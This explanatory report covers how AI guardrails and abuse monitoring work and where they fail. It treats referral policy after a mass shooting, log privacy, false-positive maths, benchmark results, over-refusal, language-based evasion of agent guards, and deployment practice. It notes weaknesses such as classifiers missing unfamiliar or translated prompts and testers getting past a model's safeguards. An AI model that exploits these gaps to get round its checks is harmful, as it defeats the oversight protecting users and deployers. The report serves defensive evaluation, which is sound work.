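In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company banned it after human review. About eight months later, police alleged that the account's owner had killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

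O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its test for telling the police. The suspect had also used a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning offenders missed. The company discovered that account only after the suspect's name became public.

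The automated detection worked, but the referral rule and the check for repeat offenders failed. By the time of the letter, OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria so that a user need not mention all of a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria. She also promised that it would regularly review the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence.

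A lower bar for referral means police may visit people who were writing fiction or expressing anger they would never act on. OpenAI gave no baseline for its count of referrals, so it's hard to tell how much effect the new criteria had (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). British Columbia has sued the company over its failure to alert the police, but no court has yet ruled that an AI company has a duty to do so (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Most of what the public knows about the review comes from OpenAI, which is contesting the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

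### Privacy of the logs

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and colleagues. A log stores all this in one place, where curious staff or thieves can read it and a court can order its disclosure. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring how developers train models. Users may also avoid asking for help they need if they know somebody might read their messages.

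Some providers delete monitoring logs after a fixed period. By default, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse of its developer platform for 30 days, though approved customers can have their content excluded or choose zero retention. Google keeps equivalent logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain powerful models. Short limits make slow misuse harder to investigate. If someone used a stolen key for three weeks, a provider with a 30-day limit would begin deleting the evidence nine days after the misuse ended.

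A deployer can also keep different parts of the log for different periods. The bank might mask names and card numbers before storing a message, delete the text after 30 days, and keep the scores, decisions and version numbers for a year. It could still detect drift after deleting the text, but it couldn't check whether an old decision was right. Aggregation like Clio's has a similar limit, since staff can't suspend an account they can't identify.

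When a deployer keeps logs on its own premises, fewer companies hold the text. A bank that runs an open-weight model can keep all its logs this way. Google can write requests and responses to a database table that the customer owns, but the table is still in Google's cloud. Local logs also need strict access controls, particularly where managers could use them to watch their staff.

A supplier that keeps no logs can't later compare traffic across customers, so it may miss an attacker using several stolen keys. A deployer that chooses zero retention therefore takes on most of the delayed review itself, and needs its own logs and people to read them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers often combine several services, so even complete logs from one supplier give only a partial view.

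## How well guardrails work

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A guardrail with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% blocks 950 of the harmful requests and misses 50. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable requests, so fewer than 9% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of blocks that are right is

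h × d / (h × d + (1 − h) × f).

When harm is rare, *f* matters far more than *d*. Catching all 1,000 harmful requests would raise the share only from 8.7% to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate changes it dramatically:

| False positive rate | Harmful requests blocked | Acceptable requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
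| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.05% | 950 | about 500 | 66% |

Guardrails with a narrow policy can achieve the lowest flag rates. Anthropic's newest weapons classifier, for example, flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. Guardrails that cover many kinds of harm tend to have much higher rates.

### Adding a second layer

A second guardrail might catch some of the 50 harmful requests that the first one missed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual calculation. If the layers fail independently, the chance that a harmful request passes all of them is the product of their miss rates. Two layers that each miss 5% of harmful requests would together miss 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), or two or three in 1,000.

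Without independence, the chance that both layers miss is

m₁ × P(second layer misses, given that the first missed),

where m₁ is the first layer's miss rate. The second factor equals the second layer's ordinary miss rate only if a miss by the first layer carries no information about the second. Usually it does, because some requests are harder to classify than others.

Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests are blunt and both layers catch all of them. The other 100 are subtle, and each layer misses half, so each still has an overall miss rate of 5%. If their errors on the subtle requests are independent, both layers miss 25 requests, ten times the 2.5 predicted by multiplying the overall rates. If both missed the same 50 requests, adding the second layer would not reduce the number missed.

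A second layer also adds false alarms. If either layer can block a request and their false alarms are independent, two layers that each have a 1% false positive rate block 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of acceptable requests, or nearly 19,900. The number would be lower if the false alarms overlapped, so correlated errors limit over-refusal even though they weaken detection.

Guardrails built from similar models probably share blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately from the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It also cites evidence that different AI models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models provided about as much information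 as two independent judges, and adding judges beyond five made almost no difference. Those panels evaluated answers rather than blocking requests, so they are only indirect evidence about guardrails.

Guardrail layers need to work in different ways. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) warns against using the same model to guard itself. A bank could combine a classifier with a fixed refund limit, because wording that misleads the classifier has no effect on the limit. A deployer can measure what a second layer adds by running it on the cases the first one missed, instead of relying on its overall detection rate.

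### The Jev study

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (November 2026), Cognetti and Krishnamachari of the University of Southern California measured how a guardrail changed the behaviour of a whole system. They used Jev, a model that answers a programmer's question with a probability, to screen prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight language model. They blocked any prompt that Jev rated at least 50% likely to be harmful.

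The test used 970 prompts from two public collections. AdvBench supplied 520 harmful prompts, and XSTest supplied 200 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones. The safe prompts, such as "What is suicide?", resemble harmful ones.

The model answered 527 of the 720 harmful prompts (73.2%) without the gate and 17 (2.4%) with it. But the gate also blocked 24 of the 250 safe prompts, and the system recorded three more as refused by the model.

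Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a tiered version. It let prompts scoring below 0.3 through, blocked those scoring 0.9 or more, and had Jev review the model's response to anything in between. This cut refusals of safe prompts from 27 to 10 but raised answers to harmful prompts from 17 to 40. A simpler change worked better. Raising the single gate's threshold to 0.765 also gave 10 refusals, and the model answered 4.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 5.6% under the tiered version. Retuning all three of the tiered version's thresholds lowered that figure to 3.9%, but this small advantage disappeared when they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. In that test, thresholds meant to refuse at most 10% of safe prompts refused 14%.

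The fall from 73.2% to 2.4% is large, but it would probably be smaller in many real systems:

- AdvBench's prompts are blatant, with an average Jev score of 0.98. The gate let the model answer 0.4% of them, compared with 7.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts.
- A larger model would probably refuse more harmful prompts without help, leaving less for the gate to do.
- The study counted any response that wasn't a refusal as an answer. A researcher who read 40 answers to harmful prompts from the unguarded model judged six of them safe.

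The false positive rate doesn't carry over to real traffic either. XSTest's safe prompts are meant to be confusing, so a gate that blocks 9.6% of them will probably block a much smaller share of ordinary questions. Both collections are also public and several years old, so developers may have trained their guardrails on them.

### Prompts the guardrail has not seen before

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested whether guardrail models score higher on familiar prompts. The study ran ten publicly available models on prompts from public collections and on 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points, for a model in IBM's Granite Guardian family.

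The two groups of prompts aren't directly comparable. The new set had 135 harmful prompts and only 10 harmless ones, while the public set was more evenly mixed, so a lenient guardrail would be less accurate on the new set even if its prompts were familiar. But the difference in mix can't explain most of Qwen3Guard's drop. Even if it passed every harmless public prompt, it must have caught over 80% of the harmful public ones, compared with at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

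Young suspects that the guardrails had been trained on the public prompts, but the new prompts may have been harder, since many presented harmful requests as professional work. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. The study also reports a total of 1,445 prompts, while the sources it lists add up to 1,545. The results still give deployers a strong reason to test guardrails on their own unpublished examples. Two of the models, including the Granite model with the smallest drop, sometimes wrote harmful content instead of giving a verdict.

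### Eighteen guardrails on one test

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) is a broader comparison that tested 18 guardrail models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, and on the reasoning and final responses from four language models. A model's written reasoning can contain harmful detail even when its final response is a refusal, which matters if users can see the reasoning.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the detection rate, *d*, with the share of blocks that are correct, *p*, as 2pd / (p + d). A perfect guardrail scores 100.

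| Guardrail tested by Wu and colleagues | Prompts | Reasoning | Final responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 |
| Average of all 18 | 75.8 | 66.3 | 70.5 |

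A guardrail's size is a poor predictor of its quality. A 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored 85.5 on prompts, well ahead of the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. ShieldGemma blocked a lot of safe material, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard were more likely to miss harmful material.

These guardrails would score much lower in ordinary use, because 57% of the test prompts were harmful and far fewer ordinary prompts are. PolyGuard 8B missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and blocked 9.1% of safe ones. At those rates, in the earlier example with 1,000 harmful requests in a million, it would catch 904 harmful requests and block about 91,000 acceptable ones, so only about 1 in 100 blocks would be correct.

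The labels used to score the guardrails are also uncertain. Three language models labelled the material by majority vote, and people stepped in only when no model in the majority could quote supporting text. One of the three was a Qwen model, which may favour Qwen3Guard if the two make similar mistakes. A guardrail can also lose points because it follows a different policy from the labellers'.

Wu and colleagues found that guardrails' explanations were much less reliable than their verdicts. The guardrails that explain their decisions scored below 15 out of 100 for overlap between the words they gave as evidence and the evidence in the answer key. This measure penalises paraphrase, so it probably understates how useful the explanations are. Even so, staff shouldn't assume that a guardrail's explanation identifies the passage that caused a block.

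### Over-refusal

False positive rates depend heavily on what the test contains. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 11 of 805 ordinary prompts (1.4%) and 22 of 1,000 prompts (2.2%) from OR-Bench, a collection meant to provoke over-refusal. Both rates are fairly low, but a guardrail can achieve low rates by letting more harmful material through, as most versions of Llama Guard did in Wu and colleagues' comparison.

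Alarming words are one cause of over-refusal. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a competing guardrail, reports results on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections. IBM's Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, though that 3.5% was only four prompts. ShieldGemma flagged none, but it blocked a lot of safe material in the test by Wu and colleagues, so either result alone would mislead a deployer about ShieldGemma.

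Tests on real traffic give a more useful figure. *PGuard* (2026) reports how often several versions of a guardrail for text and images blocked harmless requests. They blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of text requests on average, but only 0.1% to 0.6% of requests that included images or other media. Even the lowest text rate would block about 37,000 requests in the earlier example.

### Languages other than English

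Many guardrails work less well outside English, though the gap varies. *SEALGuard* (2025), which introduces a rival product, tested Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation classifier on harmful prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. Both caught fewer of the prompts in the Southeast Asian languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a multilingual testing exercise in which safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English. People rated the models' responses, so the results reflect the models' training as well as any separate guardrails.

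Wu and colleagues compared 18 guardrails, and 17 of them scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones. The mix of harmful and safe prompts may have differed between the two languages, which would affect the scores.

The most carefully controlled evidence concerns guardrails that check an agent's tool calls. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) translated the user's request in 1,220 labelled agent steps into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They kept everything else the same, including the proposed tool call and its correct label. Any change in the guardrail's verdict therefore had to come from the language of the request or from the guardrail's own randomness, which they measured separately.

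Among the 19 guardrails, error rates changed by at most about one percentage point for those built on the strongest commercial models. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps, up to 5 points more in Amharic. Some models with fewer than 10 billion parameters missed more attacks, and the worst caught 7.4 points fewer in Amharic. Guardrails trained specifically to judge agents' actions changed their verdicts most often.

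Averages can hide large failures on individual tasks. Translating one instruction into Turkish raised the share of steps that a guardrail called TS-Guard blocked in that task from 12% to 92%. The test used only 58 different instructions, so a few like this have a large effect on the results.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the most stable verdicts, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that it gave the same verdicts when they removed the user's request. A guardrail that ignores the request can't be affected by the request's language, but it also can't tell whether the user asked for the action, which a permission check often needs to establish.

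### What mathematics rules out

Better training and testing can reduce these errors, but for some policies they cannot remove them all. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, the proof from November 2026, treats a policy as a fixed set of forbidden outputs. It defines a guard as *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted output, and *exact* if it does both. A guard can easily be sound by blocking everything, or permissive by passing everything.

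The theorem is that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can classify every string correctly. It assumes that the model can produce any finite string and that the guard always reaches a verdict.

If an algorithm decides the policy, it can serve as an exact guard. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists and take any string. Because the model can produce every string, a program can search through the model's prompts and random choices until it finds a combination that produces this one. The program then gives the prompt and the string to the guard. The guard's verdict is always right, so the search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy.

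If a policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many outputs. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could add a list of corrections and turn it into an algorithm that decides the policy, which is impossible. A sound guard, which never passes a forbidden output, must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones, and a permissive guard, which never blocks a permitted output, must pass infinitely many forbidden ones.

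No guard can always tell from a program's text whether it would break a ban on deleting a certain file, because the question is undecidable. For any program, someone could write a second one that simulates the first without performing any of its actions, then deletes the file if the simulation finishes. A guard that could always tell whether the second program deletes the file could also tell whether the first ever finishes, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

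The theorem leaves a lot possible in practice:

- A guard can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly.
- If outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so an exact guard exists in principle. The proof gives no general way to build it and says nothing about how much computation it would need.
- Software that watches a program run can stop it just before it deletes the file. This works if the software sees every action and can stop each one, and guardscope's tests suggest that many current setups do not.
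- A guard can have a very low average error on ordinary traffic, even for an undecidable policy.

A guard that performs well on average can still allow large losses when someone is trying to defeat it. Suppose an attacker makes a share α of all requests, each of those requests succeeds with probability σ, and each success costs at least λ. The expected loss per request is then at least α × σ × λ. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 1% of those succeed and each success costs £1 million, the expected loss is £1 per request.

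One recommendation is that a rule against output with a certain meaning or effect should set a tolerated error rate instead of requiring that the system "never" produce it. The rule should also state the kind of use and the kind of attacker it assumes. This would give testers something to measure.

### Who guardrails work against

Ansari examined this question for twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use. Some are not guardrails, such as cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an output. Six of the mechanisms monitor a system, seven verify claims about it and seven restrict it.

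Each mechanism was rated for readiness from 1 (a major provider already had the commercial basis for it in production) to 4 (it was only an academic idea). The ratings were based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter review of Amazon's, and reflect the more cautious position where sources disagreed. Fifteen mechanisms received a 1, including output filtering, rate limits, sandboxes and permissions for agents' actions.

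A mechanism rated 1 may still fail under attack. Ansari assessed resistance to attack separately, considering developers, deployers, users and people who retrain a model, each at three levels of resources. Of the 20 mechanisms, 13 were adequate against users with few resources, six against users with moderate resources and three against users with the resources of a state.

None of the 20 mechanisms was adequate against a state-level deployer. Three offered partial protection and 17 were inadequate, mainly because a state can run a model on its own computers, where a provider's filters, logs and limits don't apply. Output filtering was adequate only against users and deployers with few resources.

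A second person independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two, which the second rater judged less ready. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when one-point differences counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they counted as disagreement. Using the second rater's ratings for those two mechanisms would reduce the number already in production from 15 to 13.

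This check covered only the readiness ratings. One person appears to have made the 240 judgements about adversaries, so the exact counts deserve less confidence than the broad conclusion.

### False assurance and layered defence

Some critics argue that guardrails can make organisations feel safer than they are. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, an opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski point out that legal risk often depends on context, so a chatbot can give misleading financial advice or treat a protected group unfairly without using a banned word. They warn that a company relying on guardrails alone "may just be managing appearances".

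Brown (2026) argues in *Runtime Guardrails Are Only as Good as They Are Effective* that including a guardrail in a system's design doesn't establish that it works, under what conditions or how reliably. If a language model judges whether an agent complied with a policy, someone needs to test that judge too, because otherwise the claim of compliance rests on the system's untested assessment of itself.

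All four authors have a commercial interest. Burt and colleagues work at Luminos.AI, an AI risk company, and Brown runs BABL AI, which sells independent assurance. Burt and colleagues also describe guardrails as mostly fast, simple filters, which leaves out logic-based checks and limits on agents' tools. But the test results support their main point. A buyer who knew only Qwen3Guard's accuracy on public prompts would have badly misjudged its performance on Young's new ones.

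Guardrails can be useful together even if none is reliable alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for several layers because no single safety technique is dependable enough. Its example compares one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. This figure illustrates the principle, but it would be dangerous to use as an estimate for a real system because similar models often make the same mistakes. If one in 1,000 harmful requests were of a type that defeated all ten techniques, the combined failure rate would be at least 0.1%, ten million times higher.

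Imperfect guardrails can still make misuse slower and harder. The UK AI Security Institute's testers needed about two days longer to get several steps of agentic work past Claude Fable 5's safeguards than to get answers to single harmful questions. That delay helps if someone is watching for repeated attempts and can suspend the account, but it offers much less protection when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

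## How an organisation chooses and runs guardrails

A deployer first has to decide what a guardrail should prevent. Shamsujjoha and colleagues at Australia's national science agency organised their 2024 taxonomy by why organisations adopt guardrails, what qualities guardrails need and how engineers can design them. They found seven motives in the literature: accuracy, privacy, security, safety, fairness, protection of intellectual property, and compliance with the law. A bank worried about privacy would mask card numbers, while one worried about accuracy would check answers against its refund rules. Neither control can replace the other, and a bank that buys a guardrail before deciding its purpose could end up with one that addresses neither concern, such as a hate speech filter.

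The taxonomy also lists eight qualities a guardrail should have: it should be accurate, generalise to new uses, allow customisation, adapt to new threats, keep records, move easily to another model, work with other software and make its decisions understandable. Some of these conflict. For example, a filter that works in any industry probably won't recognise the names of the bank's products. The list omits speed and price, which often determine what an organisation buys.

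The design choices include what the guardrail acts on, what it does, whose rules it applies, whether those rules are hard or soft, and whether a person takes part. For example, the bank might have a hard rule against ever including a full card number in a reply, and a soft rule against discussing certain scams that applies to its customer assistant but not to its fraud team's assistant.

The taxonomy already covered agents in 2024, with separate entries for their memory, plans, tools and interactions with other agents. Later research has added questions about what the user authorised, where the agent's data came from, and whether an action reaches the guardrail. A deployer should answer these questions before comparing classifiers.

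### Four sources of guardrails

| Source | Control | Cost | Who receives the text | Dependence on the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards built into the model service | Little, since the developer sets the rules | Usually part of the model's price | The model's supplier, which needs it anyway | High: changing models changes the protection |
| A cloud provider's configurable service | Choice of categories, thresholds and banned topics | A fee for each block of text | The cloud provider | Moderate: the settings need rebuilding elsewhere |
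| Self-hosted open software | Almost complete | Computers and staff | Nobody outside, if every part runs locally | Low, but the deployer does the maintenance |
| A gateway for all applications | One set of rules for all traffic | The gateway, plus any guardrails it calls | The gateway's operator and any service it calls | Varies, but one fault can affect every application |

Many deployers will need more than one source of guardrails. Built-in safeguards take the least work, but the deployer has to accept whatever changes the developer makes, as Fable 5's customers did.

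Amazon Bedrock Guardrails combines content filters, banned topics, word lists, masking and checks on answers. Google's equivalent is Model Armor, and Microsoft's is Azure AI Content Safety. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, customers can apply Amazon's guardrails to models from other companies, including OpenAI and Google. The bank could then change models and keep its guardrail, but a second company would see messages from the bank's customers.

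AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) lists a price of $0.15 per 1,000 text units for content filters and another $0.15 for banned topics, where a text unit is up to 1,000 characters. *What Is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a third-party guide from Tech Jacks Solutions, still gave $0.15 for content filters in May 2026, while AWS's European site lists about €0.26 each for content filters and banned topics.

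If each of the bank's 10,000 daily messages fills one unit and each reply fills two, running both filters on everything would cost $9 a day at the dollar price, or about €15.50 at the European price. Staff time would cost far more, because two-minute reviews of the 293 messages that the bank's guardrail blocks each day would take almost ten hours.

Self-hosting avoids the fee and can keep the text in-house, but the deployer should check whether the software calls outside services. A classifier on the bank's own server may still send every message to another company for part of its processing.

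A gateway can apply any of these guardrails, so teams don't have to connect their applications to them separately. Some gateways allow exceptions. TrueFoundry, for example, lets customers attach guardrails to a model or to a single request. If teams choose the guardrails for their own applications, the deployer needs a way to detect applications that have none.

### Writing a policy that staff can test

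The rule "The assistant must not give investment advice" is hard to test because two employees could disagree about whether a reply breaks it. The bank could instead write that the assistant must not recommend buying, selling or keeping any investment, but may explain what a product is and what it costs. It should add examples of replies that break the rule and replies that don't. Two people should then label the same 100 messages separately, and the bank should rewrite the rule wherever their labels differ.

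A policy that excludes too much also does harm. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, which proves that some policies allow no error-free guardrail, warns that complying with a guardrail does not show that losing the material it wrongly excludes was harmless. For example, an assistant can follow every rule and still leave a customer unable to find out what a pension fund charges.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) draw on their work at Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) to recommend starting from an existing list of risks and cutting it to fit. A maker of aircraft parts may care a lot about wrong technical figures but little about hateful content, while the maker of a companion chatbot could tolerate some factual errors but not hate. They also recommend that legal, product, technical and compliance staff all review the shortened list. They would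 split a category only if its parts call for different responses, and would take definitions from the law where they can. For example, the definition of hateful content could cover the characteristics that discrimination law protects.

### A delay budget

Galileo's *Production Guardrails for AI* says checks must finish in 50 to 200 milliseconds to go unnoticed by users. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* lists times of under 5 milliseconds for pattern matching, 15 to 50 for a classifier, and 25 to 150 for a small language model acting as judge. Both companies sell related products, and actual times depend on hardware and text length. Even by Splunk's figures, running all five of its check types in sequence could take up to 240 milliseconds, which is one reason to use a cascade.

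Suppose the bank's input check takes 150 milliseconds and the model takes 600 milliseconds to begin its reply. If the check runs first, the customer waits 750 milliseconds for the reply to begin. If both run at the same time, the wait is only as long as the slower of the two, 600 milliseconds, so the check adds no delay.

The model's work on rejected messages is wasted, but these make up only about 3% of traffic. But an agent must wait for the check to pass before making any tool calls, and masking must run before the model receives anything.

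The output check usually adds more delay. Suppose it takes 100 milliseconds, whatever the length of the text, and the reply is 200 tokens long:

| Arrangement | First words appear | Reply complete |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.60 s | 4.60 s |
| Input check first, no output check | 0.75 s | 4.75 s |
| Input check alongside, no output check | 0.60 s | 4.60 s |
| Input check alongside, output check every 10 tokens | 0.90 s | 4.70 s |
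| Input check alongside, output check every 50 tokens | 1.70 s | 4.70 s |
| Input check alongside, one check of the whole reply | 4.70 s | 4.70 s |

Checking in batches barely changes when the reply finishes, but it greatly changes when the customer first sees any of it. Small batches look best on that measure, but they need 20 checks instead of four. If each check rereads everything before it, the guardrail processes 2,100 tokens to screen a 200-token reply, compared with 500 for the larger batches. A service that charges at least one text unit per check would charge for 20 units, instead of one for a single check of the whole reply. Each check must also finish before the next batch arrives, or a queue builds up.

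A check that is too slow for the latency budget, such as AWS's logic-based check, can still run outside the request path. IBM's *Run-time Monitoring* describes this option.

### Trying it in record-only mode

In record-only mode, a guardrail scores live traffic and logs what it would have done, but blocks nothing. Galileo warns against skipping this step and letting a model that rates past conversations block live ones, because its delays and false alarms would then affect customers.

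Suppose the bank's guardrail flags 2,051 of 70,000 messages during a week of recording. Staff read a random 200 of the flagged messages and judge 135 of them acceptable. That suggests about 1,380 false alarms, or 2% of traffic, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. Staff would still need to review unflagged messages separately to find missed violations.

A record-only trial leaves customers unprotected while it lasts, so it suits an extra layer better than the only guardrail on a risky service. It also can't show how people behave once they are blocked. Some will reword the question, and others will give up or phone the bank.

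The deployer can then introduce blocking in stages. GovTech's guidance gives the example of logging text that scores up to 0.33, warning the user between 0.34 and 0.66, and blocking anything higher. A deployer should set its own bands based on how serious each kind of error would be. GovTech suggests catching as much as possible in healthcare and limiting false alarms in customer service.

The same guidance wrongly claims that a system is at least 95% safe if its guardrail detects unsuitable language with 95% accuracy. If only one message in 100 is unsuitable, a guardrail that never blocks anything is 99% accurate. The 95% figure also covers only one kind of harm, so it can't describe the safety of a system that might give bad medical advice in polite language.

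### When the guardrail stops working

The deployer must decide in advance whether traffic passes or stops when a guardrail is down or too slow. Splunk recommends stopping traffic if the failed check is critical to safety, such as one that removes personal data, and letting it pass if the check only adjusts tone.

A service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, which affects roughly 300 messages at the bank's volume. Letting them all through would expose the assistant to about three that break the policy, assuming violations are no more common during outages than at other times. Blocking them all would turn away 297 honest customers. Letting messages through seems clearly better for questions about opening hours. The bank should probably block refund requests, since an employee can approve the payment an hour later.

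The taxonomy lists options in between, including deferring a request, falling back to an alternative and keeping a backup running. The bank could switch to a simple word filter on its own server and disable the refund tool until the main guardrail works again.

Staff should read the settings of any guardrail software they install, because it may let traffic through unchecked without making this obvious. An example configuration in TrueFoundry's documentation sets "fail closed on unavailable" to false, which lets traffic through when the guardrail is unavailable. BrowserStack's product skips the check and lets the call proceed if nobody has enabled guardrails for the project. A deployer can test for this before launch by switching the guardrail off and seeing whether calls still go through.

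### Customers who object to a block

A customer whose message is blocked needs to know that a check stopped it and how to reach a person. The software may not provide this information. For example, a gateway from the software company Databricks returns a standard error code when it blocks a request, and the application has to turn that code into a message the customer can understand.

The notice could include a reference number so that staff can find the case. Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint* shows a verdict with a unique identifier that could be used as this number. The reviewer should see the message, the score and the rule, and should be able to correct the record and complete the customer's task. The notice doesn't need to include the exact score or wording that caused the block, since those details could help someone get around the guardrail.

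If 5% of the 198 customers whom the bank wrongly blocks each day complained, staff would have about ten cases to read. Most people who are wrongly blocked will never complain, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of the false positive rate. Appeals matter more where a violation has lasting consequences. GovTech's policy distinguishes discriminatory remarks, which might lead to a warning, from hate speech, which could lead to an immediate ban.

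### Retesting, and who decides

A guardrail may behave differently after it passes its tests, even if the deployer changes nothing. AWS, for example, updates its guardrails automatically and advises customers to keep testing them. The main model can also become less safe after harmless retraining, added documents or small edits to the system prompt, according to research cited by Goh and colleagues. Ansari writes that an agent's abilities can depend as much on its tools and memory as on its model, so adding a tool is also a reason to retest.

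The bank can keep a private set of acceptable and unacceptable messages and run it through the whole application before each planned change, and again every week to catch changes made by suppliers. Staff should look at the individual messages whose outcome changed as well as the overall score, because a new version could fix ten errors and introduce ten others without changing the score.

The organisation also has to assign responsibility for these decisions. Compliance staff could be responsible for the hard rules and each service's manager for the soft ones, while engineers run the gateway and keep it within the delay budget. One named person should decide when to loosen a threshold or switch a guardrail off, because otherwise the team that receives complaints about blocks will tend to get its way. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* argues that organisations remain responsible even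 though perfect enforcement is impossible. A deployer therefore accepts a supplier's error rate when it chooses that supplier.

### Singapore's shared service

GovTech offers guardrails to Singapore's public agencies through a shared service called Sentinel. Goh and colleagues describe the pilot behind it. The team wrote a policy covering three groups of risks: undesirable content, specialised advice and political content. They included political content because the public service has to remain neutral. They divided specialised advice into fields such as law, finance and medicine so that each application could skip irrelevant tests. For example, a chatbot that teaches biology could skip the test for medical advice because it should answer some medical questions.

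They then tested two chatbots intended for the public, using 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder variants. A language model judged whether each response was a refusal. The tests revealed problems early enough for the developers to fix them before launch. But the score covered only responses to improper prompts, so a chatbot that refused everything would have received a perfect score. The researchers say usefulness needs a separate test.

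After the pilot, GovTech began building a testing platform, Litmus, alongside Sentinel. GovTech's *Governing AI Responsibly* explains that Litmus results help an agency identify which guardrails it needs. The agency's application then sends text to Sentinel and specifies which filters to run. These include detectors for prompt injection and off-topic requests, as well as LionGuard, a classifier for harmful content. Sentinel returns the scores, and the application decides what to do. In an example from GovTech's *Quick Start* (2024), one text scored zero in every LionGuard category, 0.29 on the off-topic detector and 0.98 on the prompt injection detector. Under GovTech's example score bands, the application would log the off-topic result and block the text because of the injection score.

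An agency launching a new chatbot has no real off-topic messages from which to build a filter for them. GovTech's researchers therefore described the application's purpose to a language model and had it generate examples of misuse.

GovTech built LionGuard because Singaporeans often mix English, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and local slang in a sentence. Tan, Chua and colleagues trained the second version, described in *LionGuard 2* (2025), on 26,207 texts, of which about 20,000 were comments from Singaporean forums. Three language models, chosen from six because they agreed best with human labellers, labelled the texts. Training on local comments alone gave an average F1 score of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English data alone. Adding machine translations into Malay and Tamil made the classifier worse, apparently because the translations often lost the offensive meaning.

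| Guardrail tested by Tan and colleagues (F1 score) | Singlish | Tamil | General English |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 70.5 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | not supported | 77.4 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 | 70.6 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 64.0 | 7.4 | 77.1 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.6 | 73.0 | 77.5 |

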